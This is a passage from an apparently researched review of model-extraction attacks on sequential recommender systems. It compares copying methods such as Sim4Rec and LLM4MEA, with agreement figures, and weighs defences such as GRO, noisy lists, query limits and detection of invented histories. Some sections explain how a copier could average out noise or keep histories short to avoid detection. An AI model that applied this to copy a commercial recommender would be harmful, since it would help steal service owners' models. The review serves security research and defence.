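Other researchers have since rerun the same method on the Beauty dataset. The table shows copies made from self-generated histories. The first two studies used 5,000 histories, and Wang and colleagues used 1,000.

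| Target → surrogate | Study | Recall@10 kept | Agreement@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec → BERT4Rec | Yue and colleagues | 88% | 0.29 |
| BERT4Rec → BERT4Rec | Zhao and colleagues | 42% | 0.24 |
| BERT4Rec → BERT4Rec | Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 55% | 0.34 |
| SASRec → SASRec | Yue and colleagues | 102% | 0.36 |
| SASRec → SASRec | Zhao and colleagues | 45% | 0.60 |
| SASRec → SASRec | Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 98% | 0.42 |
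| SASRec → SASRec | Wang and colleagues | 84% | 0.13 |
| SASRec → NARM | Wang and colleagues | 85% | 0.08 |

The two later BERT4Rec copies did not reproduce the 88%, keeping only about half of the target's recall. The broader pattern did hold up, as several SASRec copies kept most of the recall while sharing fewer than half of their top ten with the target. In Wang and colleagues' NARM copy, the overlap was less than one product in ten. Of the SASRec copies, the one that most resembled its target, at 0.60, lost the most recall.

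A likely explanation is that the two measures cover different depths of the ranking. All four studies measure recall against 100 random products, so a hit means that a product ranks in roughly the top tenth of the catalogue, while agreement most likely covers only the top ten products. A copy can learn what kinds of products a customer likes and still recommend a different ten from the target. It can also reproduce many of the target's top picks but poorly rank the tens of thousands of products that never appeared in the lists it was trained on.

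This also means that the copies were judged useful on the kind of sampled test that Krichene and Rendle advise against. A copy that keeps 88% of a Beauty model's recall on such a test might be noticeably worse for a customer who sees ten products. None of these studies reports the copies' recall over the whole catalogue, which would show whether they are worse.

How closely a copy must resemble the original depends on its purpose. Yue and colleagues wanted a close imitation because they used it to work out which items to add to users' histories, or to fake profiles, so that the target would promote a product of their choice. A rival who wants to run a competing service needs only an accurate model, even if it differs from the target. Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy the easiest goal in extraction.

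The owner of the Beauty model would struggle to prove copying from the 0.29 overlap alone. Three shared products in ten is far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of ten from that catalogue would share a product about once in 550 comparisons. But a competitor who honestly trained a model on similar customers would also recommend many of the same products. Yue and colleagues' results do not include an independently trained model, so we can't tell how much of the 0.29 comes from copying.

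## How much data and how many queries do newer copying methods need?

The 2021 method needs no real data, but copying a MovieLens model with it can take a million lists. With later methods, a rival that has some real data may need only a few hundred lists, and one that has none can reduce the number by inventing more useful histories or learning more from each list.

Agreement figures are hard to compare across studies because even reruns of the 2021 method produce different results. It is fairer to judge a newer method by how much it improves on the 2021 method within the same study.

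### Starting from a few real histories

In *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Liu (2024) assume that the rival has obtained up to 10% of the target's real histories, for instance by getting into a database. That is too little data to train a good recommender, so the rival uses it to learn how real users respond to recommendations and trains the surrogate on invented histories as before.

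The rival first checks, for each step of a real history, whether the user's next item is on the target's list at that point. From the steps where it is, a small model called the sampler learns which listed item a person would pick. A companion model learns to predict when a person will ignore the list. To extend an invented history, the rival uses the companion model to decide whether the next item should come from the list. If so, the sampler picks it. Otherwise, the rival draws an item at random from the whole catalogue.

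Zhang and Liu tested this on the same three datasets and architectures as Yue and colleagues, with 5,000 invented histories. Average Agreement@10 was 0.643, compared with 0.570 for self-generated histories and 0.450 for random ones. Most of the gain came from Beauty, where the average rose from 0.352 to 0.514. They also added a loss term that corrects items the surrogate ranks too high or too low, but on its own it raised the average by only 0.01.

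The amount of real data hardly mattered. Without the extra loss term, the average was 0.630 with 1% of the histories and 0.640 with 10%. For Beauty, 1% is about 400 customers. It is not certain that the real histories caused the improvement, because the method also puts random catalogue items into the invented histories. That alone should help on Beauty, where self-generated histories leave out many products. The experiments don't include a version that mixes in random items without any real data.

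### Using a competitor's own data

A competitor usually has users of its own. To simulate this, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, split each dataset in half. They trained the target model on one half and gave the other to a simulated competitor, so the two had different users but the same items. This split favors the attacker, since real competitors rarely have such similar customers and catalogues. The simulated competitor also had 10% of the target's data.

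Most of the targets were older recommenders that ignore the order of a history and learn one embedding for each user. The rival first trains a helper model on its own data, which gives it an embedding for every item. The surrogate learns embeddings too, and combines the two:

item embedding = a × surrogate's embedding + b × helper's embedding, with a + b = 1.

A small attention network sets a and b separately for each user and item. The rival trains the surrogate on its 10% of the target's data, then requests a 50-item list for each user in that data and trains on those lists too. On MovieLens-1M, if the 10% is a tenth of the target's users, that comes to about 300 lists.

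| What the rival uses | BPR on MovieLens-1M | LMF on Steam | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the target's data | 0.499 | 0.018 | 0.485 |
| The same, plus queries | 0.511 | 0.250 | 0.595 |
| The same, plus its own data | 0.628 | 0.682 | 0.642 |
| All three | 0.651 | 0.955 | 0.736 |

(BPR and LMF are two of the older recommenders, and the figures are agreement with the target's lists.)

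When the rival skipped the attention network and only used the helper's embeddings as a starting point for the surrogate's, agreement with BPR on MovieLens-1M was 0.490, no better than without the extra data.

In two rows of the table, the surrogate agreed substantially with the target without any queries. In one Steam test, a surrogate trained solely on a tenth of the target's data matched 85% of its recommendations. Both models probably recommended much the same popular games to everyone. An owner who found such an overlap might wrongly conclude that the rival had queried the service.

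Data can also replace many queries to a sequential recommender. Zhu and colleagues attacked SASRec on MovieLens-1M and achieved agreement of 0.617. The 2021 method reached only 0.062 with 20 times as many queries and 0.513 with 30 times as many. Such a steep jump suggests unstable training, so the exact ratio isn't very reliable.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, removed the need for real data here too. The rival invents interactions and uses them to train a surrogate with graph convolutions, which blend each user's embedding with those of connected items, and each item's with those of connected users. They chose this design after comparing several kinds of surrogate. Against LightGCN, it did 17.4% better than the version of Zhu and colleagues' method that uses 10% of the target's data plus queries.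 LightGCN is also a graph-convolution model, so the surrogate benefited from a similar architecture.

### Inventing more useful histories

Sim4Rec, by Wang and colleagues, copies sequential recommenders without real data, and its main tests allow only 1,000 histories. It first corrects the bias towards popular items in self-generated histories. The rival still extends each history from the target's list, but an item already used f times gets a weight of 1/(f + 1). A different formula applies from the third use onwards. The weight also halves if the item is already in the current history.

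Suppose the target's list for an invented user contains the heist film, the courtroom drama and the spy thriller. The rival has used the heist film twice, including once in this history, the courtroom drama once in another history, and the spy thriller never. Their weights are 1/6, 1/2 and 1, so the rival has a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of picking them, respectively.

The rival trains a generator, a model that produces new histories, on the corrected histories. It rewards the generator for histories on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and trains the surrogate on the target's lists for those histories. The rival therefore uses its queries on histories that the surrogate still gets wrong.

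Sim4Rec also uses a different loss. Let s₁ to sₖ be the surrogate's scores for the target's list, in the target's order, and let N be the sum of exp(n) over the scores n of some random negatives. The surrogate's probability for the whole list is the product, for i from 1 to k, of

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(sₖ) + N),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of that product. Each factor is the chance of drawing the right item next, from a pool of the listed items that remain and all the negatives.

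The half-trained surrogate in Ana's earlier example scored her three films 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, and three negatives 0.5, 1.8 and 0.2. The factors are 0.246, 0.486 and 0.234, so the probability is 0.028 and the loss is 3.58. The last factor is low mainly because one negative, at 1.8, outscores the courtroom drama, at 1.0, an error that the 2021 loss missed.

With 1,000 histories, Sim4Rec's average Agreement@10 was 0.524, compared with 0.400 for the 2021 method and 0.295 for random histories. The gain was only 0.02 to 0.03 when the target and the copy were both NARM models, but much larger when the target was SASRec. On Steam, agreement between NARM copies and a SASRec target rose from 0.187 to 0.579. In one Beauty test, Sim4Rec needed 2,000 histories to reach 0.374, while the 2021 method needed 5,000 for a comparable result.

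Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Average agreement fell by 0.147 without the training on corrected histories and by 0.065 without the search for disagreements. The popularity weights were especially important on Beauty, where removing them reduced agreement between a SASRec copy and a NARM target from 0.369 to 0.154.

In *BECOME*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) also try to make good use of a limited query budget. Their rival evaluates the target at intervals and uses the results to decide where to direct the remaining queries. When it extends a history, it limits how often each item appears while still taking the target's ranking into account. In *BAHSD*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that dense and sparse histories need different training, so they adapt the distillation to each. Dense histories can bias a copy towards local patterns, while sparse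 ones get flat, noisy predictions that the copy may overfit.

### Guessing how strongly the target prefers each item

Because the lists leave out the target's scores, Zhang and colleagues use assumed values instead in their February 2026 method. The item at position j gets a value of 0.97^(j − 1), so the values start at 1 and shrink by 3% at each step. A softmax then turns them into probabilities:

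pⱼ = exp(vⱼ / 0.5) / Σ exp(vᵢ / 0.5),

where vⱼ is the value at position j. For Ana's three films the probabilities are 0.353, 0.333 and 0.314. On a list of 100, the first item gets about 6.7 times the weight of the last. The surrogate learns to match these probabilities as well as the order, for which Zhang and colleagues keep the 2021 loss.

The weights are the same for every list, so they contain no new information about the target. The real scores of Ana's three films were a near-tie followed by a large drop, but the assumed probabilities fall by about the same amount from each film to the next. Zhang and colleagues justify the decay on the grounds that people pay less attention to items further down a list, but that is weak evidence of the target's scores. The method may help because a gentle decline is easier to learn than a fixed margin between every pair of neighbours.

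Agreement@10 was higher than with the 2021 method for all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the average rose from 0.574 to 0.627. The improvement depends on the rate of decay. For NARM on MovieLens-1M, agreement was 0.757 with a decay factor of 0.97 but about 10% lower with a factor of 0.7, which is below the 2021 method's 0.747.

### A language model that plays the user

Zhao and colleagues built LLM4MEA on the idea that a language model could choose items more like a person than random selection would. The rival starts each history and requests lists as in 2021, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picks the next item. The prompt includes the imaginary user's preferences, some previously viewed items and the target's list, so the rival needs the items' titles as well as their IDs.

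Long histories make the prompts expensive and harder for the language model to use. LLM4MEA therefore compresses the history by keeping only items from the beginning and the end, an idea from research on human memory. To keep the simulated user's tastes from drifting, the language model summarizes them once the history reaches a set length, and later prompts include that summary.

The rival also corrects for two biases. The language model favours items near the top of a list. When Zhao and colleagues showed it 100 randomly chosen Beauty products, 70% of its picks came from the first 30 positions. The rival therefore shuffles the target's list before putting it in the prompt. The language model also can only pick items that the target recommends. To reach the rest of the catalogue, the rival adds histories made entirely of random items, enough to cover 90% of the catalogue on average.

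Covering 90% of a catalogue takes about 2.3 random draws per item, since ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For Beauty's 54,542 products, that is roughly 126,000 draws. If each history has 50 items, as in the 2021 experiments, about 2,500 of the 5,000 histories would have to be random. Steam would need about 600 random histories.

Using the language model to copy a NARM model trained on Beauty cost $7.69 and took less than two hours when the language model picked five items at a time. Picking one at a time would cost about $38. These figures don't include training the surrogate or anything the rival might pay for access to the target.

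Zhao and colleagues report that LLM4MEA improved on the 2021 method by an average of 51.9% in Agreement@1 and 37.7% in Agreement@10.

### Random histories do most of the work

Two cases inflate those averages. On Beauty, the 2021 method reached an Agreement@10 of only 0.321 against NARM and 0.244 against BERT4Rec. LLM4MEA roughly doubled the first figure and nearly tripled the second. Over the other seven combinations of model and dataset, the average gain in Agreement@10 is only about 10%.

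The 2021 method is also a weak baseline in this study, because random histories beat it on average. Zhao and colleagues report that LLM4MEA improves on random histories by 22.2% in Agreement@1 and 11.0% in Agreement@10. For NARM on Beauty, LLM4MEA's Agreement@10 was 0.639, compared with 0.626 for random histories. For BERT4Rec, random histories scored higher than LLM4MEA on Beauty (0.701 to 0.674) and on Games, a set of Amazon video-game reviews (0.564 to 0.512).

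Zhao and colleagues also tested the language model's histories without the added random ones. These are averages over all nine combinations:

| Histories | Agreement@1 | Agreement@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.493 | 0.627 | 0.594 |
| Self-generated (2021 method) | 0.484 | 0.565 | 0.532 |
| Language model only | 0.512 | 0.595 | 0.535 |
| Language model plus random (LLM4MEA) | 0.613 | 0.697 | 0.579 |

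Replacing random picks from the target's list with the language model's picks raised Agreement@10 by 0.03, and adding random histories raised it by another 0.10. About three-quarters of LLM4MEA's advantage over the 2021 method therefore appeared only after random histories were added, which the language model had no part in writing.

No experiment adds the same random histories to the 2021 method, which would help show how much the language model contributes. In the nearest comparison, where the rival also had some real histories, the 2021 method averaged 0.651 and the language model without random histories averaged 0.662. If random histories helped the 2021 method as much as real ones did, the language model would be contributing very little.

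The invented data supports this reading. Compared with self-generated histories, LLM4MEA's were 65% closer to the real data in how often each item appears, but less than 5% closer in which items follow each other. If the language model were imitating people convincingly, the order should have improved more. However, LLM4MEA's data also includes random histories, which lower the second figure, so the language model's own histories may have been more realistic than that.

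Random histories may not always do this well. In Zhang and Liu's rerun with BERT4Rec on Beauty, random histories reached an Agreement@10 of only 0.051, close to the 2021 result and far below Zhao and colleagues'. But with NARM on Beauty, Zhang and Liu also found that random histories beat self-generated ones, by 0.501 to 0.410. Together with the effect of Sim4Rec's popularity weights, this suggests that on a large, sparse catalogue, querying more items matters more than making each imaginary customer believable. Random histories don't provide a sensible order, which is probably why the mixture gave higher agreement than either kind alone.

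A rival who wants accurate recommendations rather than a faithful copy has even less reason to use a language model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, random histories gave a slightly higher average Recall@10 than LLM4MEA, without the cost of running a language model.

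## Are recommenders more exposed than other models, and can copying be prevented?

Researchers have tested nearly all of these copying methods on recommenders that they trained themselves and could query without limit. Under those conditions, a recommender looks about as easy to copy as an image classifier or a language model. A consumer feed on a live service is probably harder to copy than either, though nobody has measured by how much. Owners can make copying slower and the copies worse, but the defences tested so far either have drawbacks for users or still allow some form of copying.

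### What each kind of model gives a copier

| | Image classifier | Language model | Sequential recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid query | Any picture | Any text | A sequence of one service's item IDs |
| Usual answer | A label, sometimes with probabilities | Text | A ranked list |
| Ready-made queries | Public photographs | Public text | None, but the target's lists can supply them |

A shop has to show what it sells, and this public catalogue removes an obstacle to copying its recommender. Copiers of other models never faced that obstacle, so the catalogue isn't a special weakness. Yue and colleagues, for example, cite earlier work that copied language models with random strings of words.

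The ranked list is a better reason to think recommenders are more exposed. An ordered list of 100 films from MovieLens-1M's 3,416 could in principle carry about 1,170 bits of information, while a label from 1,000 image classes carries at most 10. Real lists carry much less, because similar histories get similar lists. A few hundred words from a chatbot also carry a lot of information, so this distinguishes recommenders from image classifiers but not from language models.

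The same is true of the target's ability to supply realistic queries. A language model can write its own prompts, but an image classifier can't generate images, so attackers without suitable photographs have had to train a separate generator. Histories generated by the recommender have helped less than Yue and colleagues expected, because random ones sometimes produce closer copies.

The last argument is that a copier's queries are hard to distinguish from those of an unusual customer. Some defences for image classifiers look for queries unlike the training data. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, argue that this is harder for recommenders because real users behave so irregularly. That is plausible, but they did not test a detector, and some of the invented histories used as queries look easier to spot than they suggest.

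### Why a live feed is harder to copy

One protection is that histories from other services are useless to a rival, but this protection is weaker when two services sell the same things. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of items that the rival's data had in common with the target's from 10% to 100%. The rival's data noticeably improved the copy even when the overlap was low.

Consumer feeds also usually hide their scores. Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued that a surrogate trained on item order alone has too little to learn from and is often unstable or overfitted. Sparse data, as in the Beauty experiments, makes the problem worse.

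On a real service, the rival also has to build each viewing history. In the laboratory, it can submit a history of 200 films as a single query. On Ana's film service, it would have to open an account and play the films one after another, then use a new account or clear the history before building the next one. If the service counts a film only after someone has watched all of it, 200 films of 90 minutes take 300 hours. Two hundred half-minute clips take 100 minutes, so short-video feeds are much more exposed in this respect.

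Viewing time causes another problem if the recommender uses it as an input. Two accounts that started the same films in the same order might get different lists because one abandoned half the films. A rival that recorded only the titles would be training on contradictory examples. The rival could also record its accounts' viewing times, but then it would have many more combinations to cover.

The speed of collection matters because the model and the items it recommends keep changing. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which collected recommendations from live websites, kept to four requests a minute. At that pace, collecting the million lists used to make a MovieLens copy would take 174 days. Fifty accounts working in parallel could finish in three and a half days, but would be more conspicuous. Film catalogues change fairly slowly, but on X, lists collected over several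 months would reflect many different versions of the model and contain mostly posts that no longer circulate.

Finally, the list on the screen is rarely the output of one model. X first selects candidate posts and then ranks them, applying filters and hand-set multipliers as well. Amazon Web Services' documentation page *PredictedItem* describes a list that can mix the model's own picks with promoted items, popular placeholders, and "exploration" items, which have little interaction data or seem less relevant to the user. A surrogate can learn the usual mixture, but not a promotion that began yesterday. Some services already use exploration for other reasons, and it adds some noise to the lists, much like the defences researchers have proposed.

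### Commercial services often return scores

Amazon Personalize trains a recommender on a client's data and answers requests from the client's website or app. Its clients can see a good deal more than their shoppers can. According to AWS's *Real-time item recommendations in Amazon Personalize*, two of its model types return a score between 0 and 1 with each recommended item. The service calculates it as

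score of item i = exp(u · vᵢ) / Σ exp(u · vⱼ),

where u is the user's embedding, vᵢ is the item's, and the sum covers every scored item. It returns no scores for its ready-made industry recommenders or for lists of similar items. Google's retail service returns a ranked list and adds scores if the caller asks for them, according to Google Cloud's *PredictResponse*.

Such scores let a rival work out how far apart the films are, which a bare list hides. Ana's five films had raw scores of 0.83, 0.82, 0.54, 0.27 and 0.13, and the formula turns the first three into 0.263, 0.260 and 0.197. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these equals the difference between their raw scores. That difference is about 0.01 for the spy thriller and the heist film, which nearly tied for first, and about 0.28 for the second and third films.

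With scores from enough users, a rival can come close to recovering the item table. In a model with two-number embeddings, like Ana's, the score differences for two users with different tastes determine the relative position of every scored film, apart from a choice of coordinates. A real model needs about as many users as its embeddings have numbers, plus scores for the whole catalogue. Personalize returns at most 500 items per request, so a rival would have to assemble the catalogue from overlapping lists. It would also have to copy the part of the model that turns a history into a user embedding. Even with these limits, the method recovers far more than any of those that work from lists without scores.

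| | Shopper on a website | Client of Amazon Personalize |
|---|---|---|
| Items per list | Whatever the page shows | Up to 500 |
| Scores | Usually hidden | Returned by some model types |
| Promoted and exploratory items | Often unmarked | Labelled, with the newest model type |
| Time to collect a million lists | 174 days at 4 a minute | 33 minutes at 500 a second |

The limits in the right-hand column come from AWS's *Amazon Personalize endpoints and quotas*. The 33 minutes is a minimum, because the client would also have to record the invented histories and wait for the recommendations to update.

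The person with this access is normally the client, who supplied the training data and has little reason to steal the model trained on it. The risk comes from a contractor with the client's credentials, or from a website that carelessly passes the scores to visitors' browsers. Withholding scores altogether would inconvenience honest clients. AWS's *Amazon Personalize now provides scores for recommended items* (2020) suggests using the scores to drop weak recommendations or to balance relevance against sponsored content.

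### What researchers have copied from live platforms

*Reverse Attack* provides the best evidence from real services. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collected data from Amazon, Airbnb and NetEase Music by opening a random item, recording the similar items displayed beside it, moving to one of those, and repeating the process. On MovieLens, which recommends films based on a user's ratings, they rated films and recorded the recommendations.

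They then trained a surrogate that represents each item as 128 numbers. Training moves an item closer to those the site recommended alongside it, especially the highly ranked ones, and further from the rest. They tested the surrogate by checking, for items from the collection, how many of the site's top ten recommendations were also in the surrogate's top ten.

| Lists collected from | Items collected | Share of all items | Top-ten overlap |
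|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 25% | 97.4% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 20% | 93.5% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 7.6% | 81.3% |
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 0.014% | 73.8% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | Not reported | 80.1% |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | Not reported | 79.0% |

These figures are higher than almost any agreement in the sequential experiments, but the task is much easier. Most of the lists depend on the item on the page, not on a user's history. The test items also came from the collection used for training. For Manhattan, the test covered all 5,000 collected items, so the 97.4% largely measures how well the surrogate reproduced lists it was trained on. It provides little evidence about the three-quarters of Manhattan listings outside the collection. For Amazon, nearly all of the 350 million products were untested.

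Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also checked whether their surrogate represented items in the same way as the target. They trained five recommenders on MovieLens-1M themselves so that they could compare the similarity between each pair of films in the two models. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.68, which they describe as high, but the models could still differ considerably on films that never appeared together on a list.

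A rival could certainly use this method to build a decent "customers also viewed" panel for part of a shop. It is less clear that it would work on personalised feeds. Yue and colleagues cite a study that planted fake views in users' histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search, which at least shows that outsiders can influence what live systems recommend. Audits with test accounts rely on the same access, but they usually aim to find out what a platform promotes and do not need to train a surrogate. There seems to be no published case of anyone extracting a large commercial feed.

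### How much bigger production models are

Amazon Personalize can train on up to 5 million items and 3 billion interactions. That is about 90 times as many items as Beauty, the largest catalogue in the main experiments, and about 700 times as many interactions as Steam. Many clients will have far less data than these limits allow, but Amazon's own catalogue of 350 million products is more than 6,000 times the size of Beauty's.

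Few companies publish the size of their production models, but the item table allows a rough estimate. With 128 numbers per item, the table would hold about 440,000 numbers for MovieLens-1M and 640 million for a catalogue of 5 million items.

A rival's usual number of queries would cover very little of a catalogue that size. The histories used for Beauty contain 250,000 entries, so they would include at most one item in 20. A rival choosing items at random, as LLM4MEA does, would need about 11.5 million draws, or 230,000 histories, to reach 90% of the catalogue. A well-funded competitor with fast access could do this, but it would be hard to do unnoticed through a consumer website. The laboratory results therefore apply best to a small shop or film service, which is also least likely to have a security team watching for extraction.

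### Training the target to mislead a copier

Zhang and Chen proposed what they believe was the first defence against extraction designed for recommenders, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO). It is meant to prevent copying, whereas watermarks only help an owner recognise a copy. GRO trains the target alongside a simulated copier, called the student. The student learns from the target's lists using essentially the 2021 loss, while the target learns to produce lists that increase the student's loss.

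The difficulty is that training relies on gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the loss. A ranked list has no small changes, because an item is either in third place or it isn't. GRO therefore rewrites the list as a swap matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each item in the catalogue. Each row has a 1 under the item in that position and 0 everywhere else. For Ana's list:

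| Position | Spy thriller | Heist film | Courtroom drama | Romantic comedy | Nature documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by the student's scores for all five films gives the scores in the target's order, which is the order used to compute the loss. The loss is now a function of the matrix's entries, so every entry has a gradient, including the zeros. The entry with the largest gradient in each row shows which item would increase the student's loss the most in that position.

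Suppose the student scores the five films 2.0, 2.4, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. It wrongly scores the heist film above the spy thriller, so its loss would fall if the film in first place had a higher score. The most harmful film to put there is therefore the nature documentary, which has the lowest score. A higher score in second place would raise the loss, so the most harmful film there is the one with the highest score, the heist film, which is already in that place. In third place, the courtroom drama doesn't beat the romantic comedy by the required margin of 1.0, so the nature documentary is again the most harmful choice.

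That would give Ana a nature documentary, a heist film and the same nature documentary again. No service could show such a list, and she would hate it anyway. GRO therefore only nudges the target towards it, with an extra loss:

1/k × Σ max(0, tᵢ − tᵢ′ + m),

where tᵢ is the target's own score for the film now in position i, tᵢ′ is its score for the harmful film, and m is a margin. With a margin of zero, Ana's list gives (0.70 + 0 + 0.41)/3 = 0.37. Training reduces this by raising the documentary's score relative to the other two films, while the target's ordinary loss keeps pulling it back towards what people actually watch. A weight λ sets the balance. The best value was 0.1 for MovieLens-1M, 1.0 for the larger MovieLens-20M and 0.001 for Steam, with no obvious pattern, so an owner would have to run trial extractions to find it.

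Zhang and Chen protected BERT4Rec models with GRO and copied them using 3,000 self-generated histories. The copies predicted users' choices much less accurately than copies of unprotected models, even when the copier used NARM and GRO's student model used BERT4Rec. They also compared GRO with shuffling or reversing each list of 100 items. On the Steam dataset, copies made under either alternative still did about as well as the target or better. Shuffling hides the order but still shows which 100 items are on the list, and that may be enough to train a useful copy.

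Zhang and Chen measured the copies' accuracy but not their agreement with the target, and they tested only copiers that used the loss the student had trained with. A copier that used Sim4Rec's loss, or histories written by a language model, might be harder to mislead.

Zhang and colleagues later measured GRO's cost over the whole catalogue, as a comparison for their own watermark:

| Target's Recall@10 | Without GRO | With GRO | Relative loss |
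|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 20.16% | 18.08% | 10.3% |
| MovieLens-20M | 14.96% | 13.95% | 6.8% |
| Steam | 19.93% | 19.87% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Beauty | 2.96% | 2.85% | 3.7% |

With GRO, about 21 fewer users in every thousand on MovieLens-1M would find their next film in the top ten. The relative loss was greater at the top of the list, where Recall@1 fell by 29%, from 3.65% to 2.58%. Few businesses would accept that loss to prevent copying that may never happen. On Steam, the loss is so small that GRO might be worth using.

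### Adding wrong items to the list

A simpler defence is to replace some recommendations with random items. Zhao and colleagues replaced a tenth of each list from a NARM model trained on Beauty and then copied the model in three ways:

| Histories used | Agreement@10 before | Agreement@10 after | Copy's Recall@10 before | Copy's Recall@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.626 | 0.356 | 0.470 | 0.365 |
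| Self-generated (2021 method) | 0.321 | 0.323 | 0.364 | 0.360 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.397 |

The defence greatly reduced the fidelity of two kinds of copy but had almost no effect on the third, possibly because the random items also helped the 2021 method. That method's histories are skewed towards popular products, but once a tenth of each list is random, about a tenth of its picks come from the rest of the catalogue, which may offset the noise. The test used one model and one dataset, so the result could also be a quirk of the Beauty data.

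The copy made with LLM4MEA kept 85% of its earlier recall, so a rival who cared more about good recommendations than faithful imitation would lose much less than one would expect from the agreement figures.

Zhao and colleagues call the effect on the recommender "slight" but give no measurement. If every item has a one-in-ten chance of replacement, the right item disappears from the top ten a tenth of the time, and a random replacement almost never makes up for the loss. Recall@10 should therefore fall by about 10%. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, that would leave it at 18.1%, almost exactly the same as with GRO. On the other three datasets, GRO would reduce recall less. An owner could spare users by replacing only items far down the list, but the copier would then also receive the top of the list unaltered.

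If the service draws new random items each time, a rival could also remove much of the noise by repeating its queries. Requesting the same list three times and keeping whatever appears at least twice would recover about 97% of the real items and almost none of the false ones. The owner can prevent this by always making the same replacements for the same history, though the rival could then vary the history slightly to get different replacements.

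Zhu and colleagues replaced between 5 and 25 items in lists of 50 with popular items instead of random ones, reasoning that people rarely mind seeing a popular film. As they replaced more items, both the copies' agreement with the target and the target's recall fell.

The agreement figures probably exaggerate the protection, because even rivals that sent no queries appeared to do worse when noise was added to the lists. Their copies never used those lists, so the noise could only have affected the comparison researchers used to measure them. With half of each list replaced, even a perfect copy of the original model would seem to fail much of the time.

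### Shorter lists and query limits

Shortening the recommendation list made Zhao and colleagues' copies worse, and users lose little because they seldom look at 100 recommendations. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, the copy's agreement with the target also usually rose as lists grew from 10 items to 100. The exception was a neural-network recommender called NCF, where the lists added almost nothing to what the rival already knew from its share of the target's data. A short list therefore gives little protection against a rival that has obtained real user histories. On a feed that keeps loading as the user scrolls, a short list may only force the rival to make more requests.

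Limiting the number of requests is more likely to work for recommenders than for language models. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the first few histories improved the copy most, so a strict enough limit should leave a rival with a noticeably worse copy. For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared four extraction methods with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries and found that more queries did not consistently improve the copy. With one method, the copy became much less capable between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, while two others produced copies that stayed capable but became less faithful to the target.

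A limit on requests per account is easy to get around with more accounts, and a limit on a whole service has to be high enough for its busiest hour. Some limits are unrelated to theft. LiftIgniter, which supplies recommendations to other websites, explains in *Rate Limits* that its cap on requests protects clients from large bills caused by fake users.

### Watching for invented histories

Zhang and Liu list detecting anomalous users as future work, and none of the extraction studies tests it. But the published figures allow a rough check. The owner can see whether, at each step of a user's history, the next item was in the model's top 100.

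| Share of next items in the top 100 | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 60.6% | 43.7% | 11.7% |
| Random histories | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Self-generated histories | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for real users are the Recall@100 scores Zhang and colleagues report for BERT4Rec. The figures for random histories are 100 divided by the catalogue size. Self-generated histories score 100% because of how the rival builds them.

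Long random histories should stand out. Even on Beauty, if each purchase is independent, a real customer with 50 purchases has only about a 1 in 450 chance of never choosing from the top 100, while more than nine in ten random histories of that length never do. With nine purchases, the average for Beauty, over a third of real customers would never choose from the top 100 either. A rival could therefore hide by keeping its histories short, but it would have to open many more accounts. That still helps the owner, because random histories accounted for most of the attack's success in LLM4MEA.

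Self-generated histories are harder to detect on a live service than the table implies. The real users in these datasets weren't choosing from BERT4Rec's lists, but people on a feed mostly click on what it shows them, so they could also score close to 100%. A copier can also lower its score by adding a few items from outside the list, as Zhang and Liu's method already does. Zhang and Chen expect query detection to fail because a copier can change its query pattern.

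The owner also has to decide what to do about a suspicious account. LiftIgniter doesn't block users who send a lot of activity, but may exclude activity that looks automated from its machine learning. This keeps fake behaviour out of the model but doesn't stop the account from collecting lists. Zhang and Chen describe a defence for image classifiers that gives misleading answers only to suspicious queries. A recommender could similarly replace items only in suspicious accounts' lists, leaving most customers unaffected. This would harm real people with unusual tastes, who already tend to get the worst recommendations.

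## Why can ownership rarely be settled by comparing files?

An owner may have to prove that a rival copied its recommender, but it usually can't get the rival's files to compare with its own. Even if it could, a surrogate's parameters would not match the original's. A thief who took the real files can disguise them, and retraining changes them further, though an expert with both sets of files can often still recognise a copy. A Chinese court has relied on a comparison of files for another kind of AI model.

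### The accused company has the files

Comparing parameters requires the files of both models, but a rival runs its recommender on its own servers and shows outsiders only the recommendation lists. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) propose such a comparison for language models and note that it can't check a model available only through an interface. Zhang and colleagues think existing parameter watermarks would work directly on recommenders, but they developed a watermark that an owner can check with queries because access to a suspect's parameters is "not always feasible".

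A court can order the rival to disclose its files, but the owner needs grounds for suspicion first. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage plan in which the owner collects evidence through queries and then gets access to the parameters through law enforcement. Evidence from the model's behaviour therefore matters even when a comparison of files eventually settles the case.

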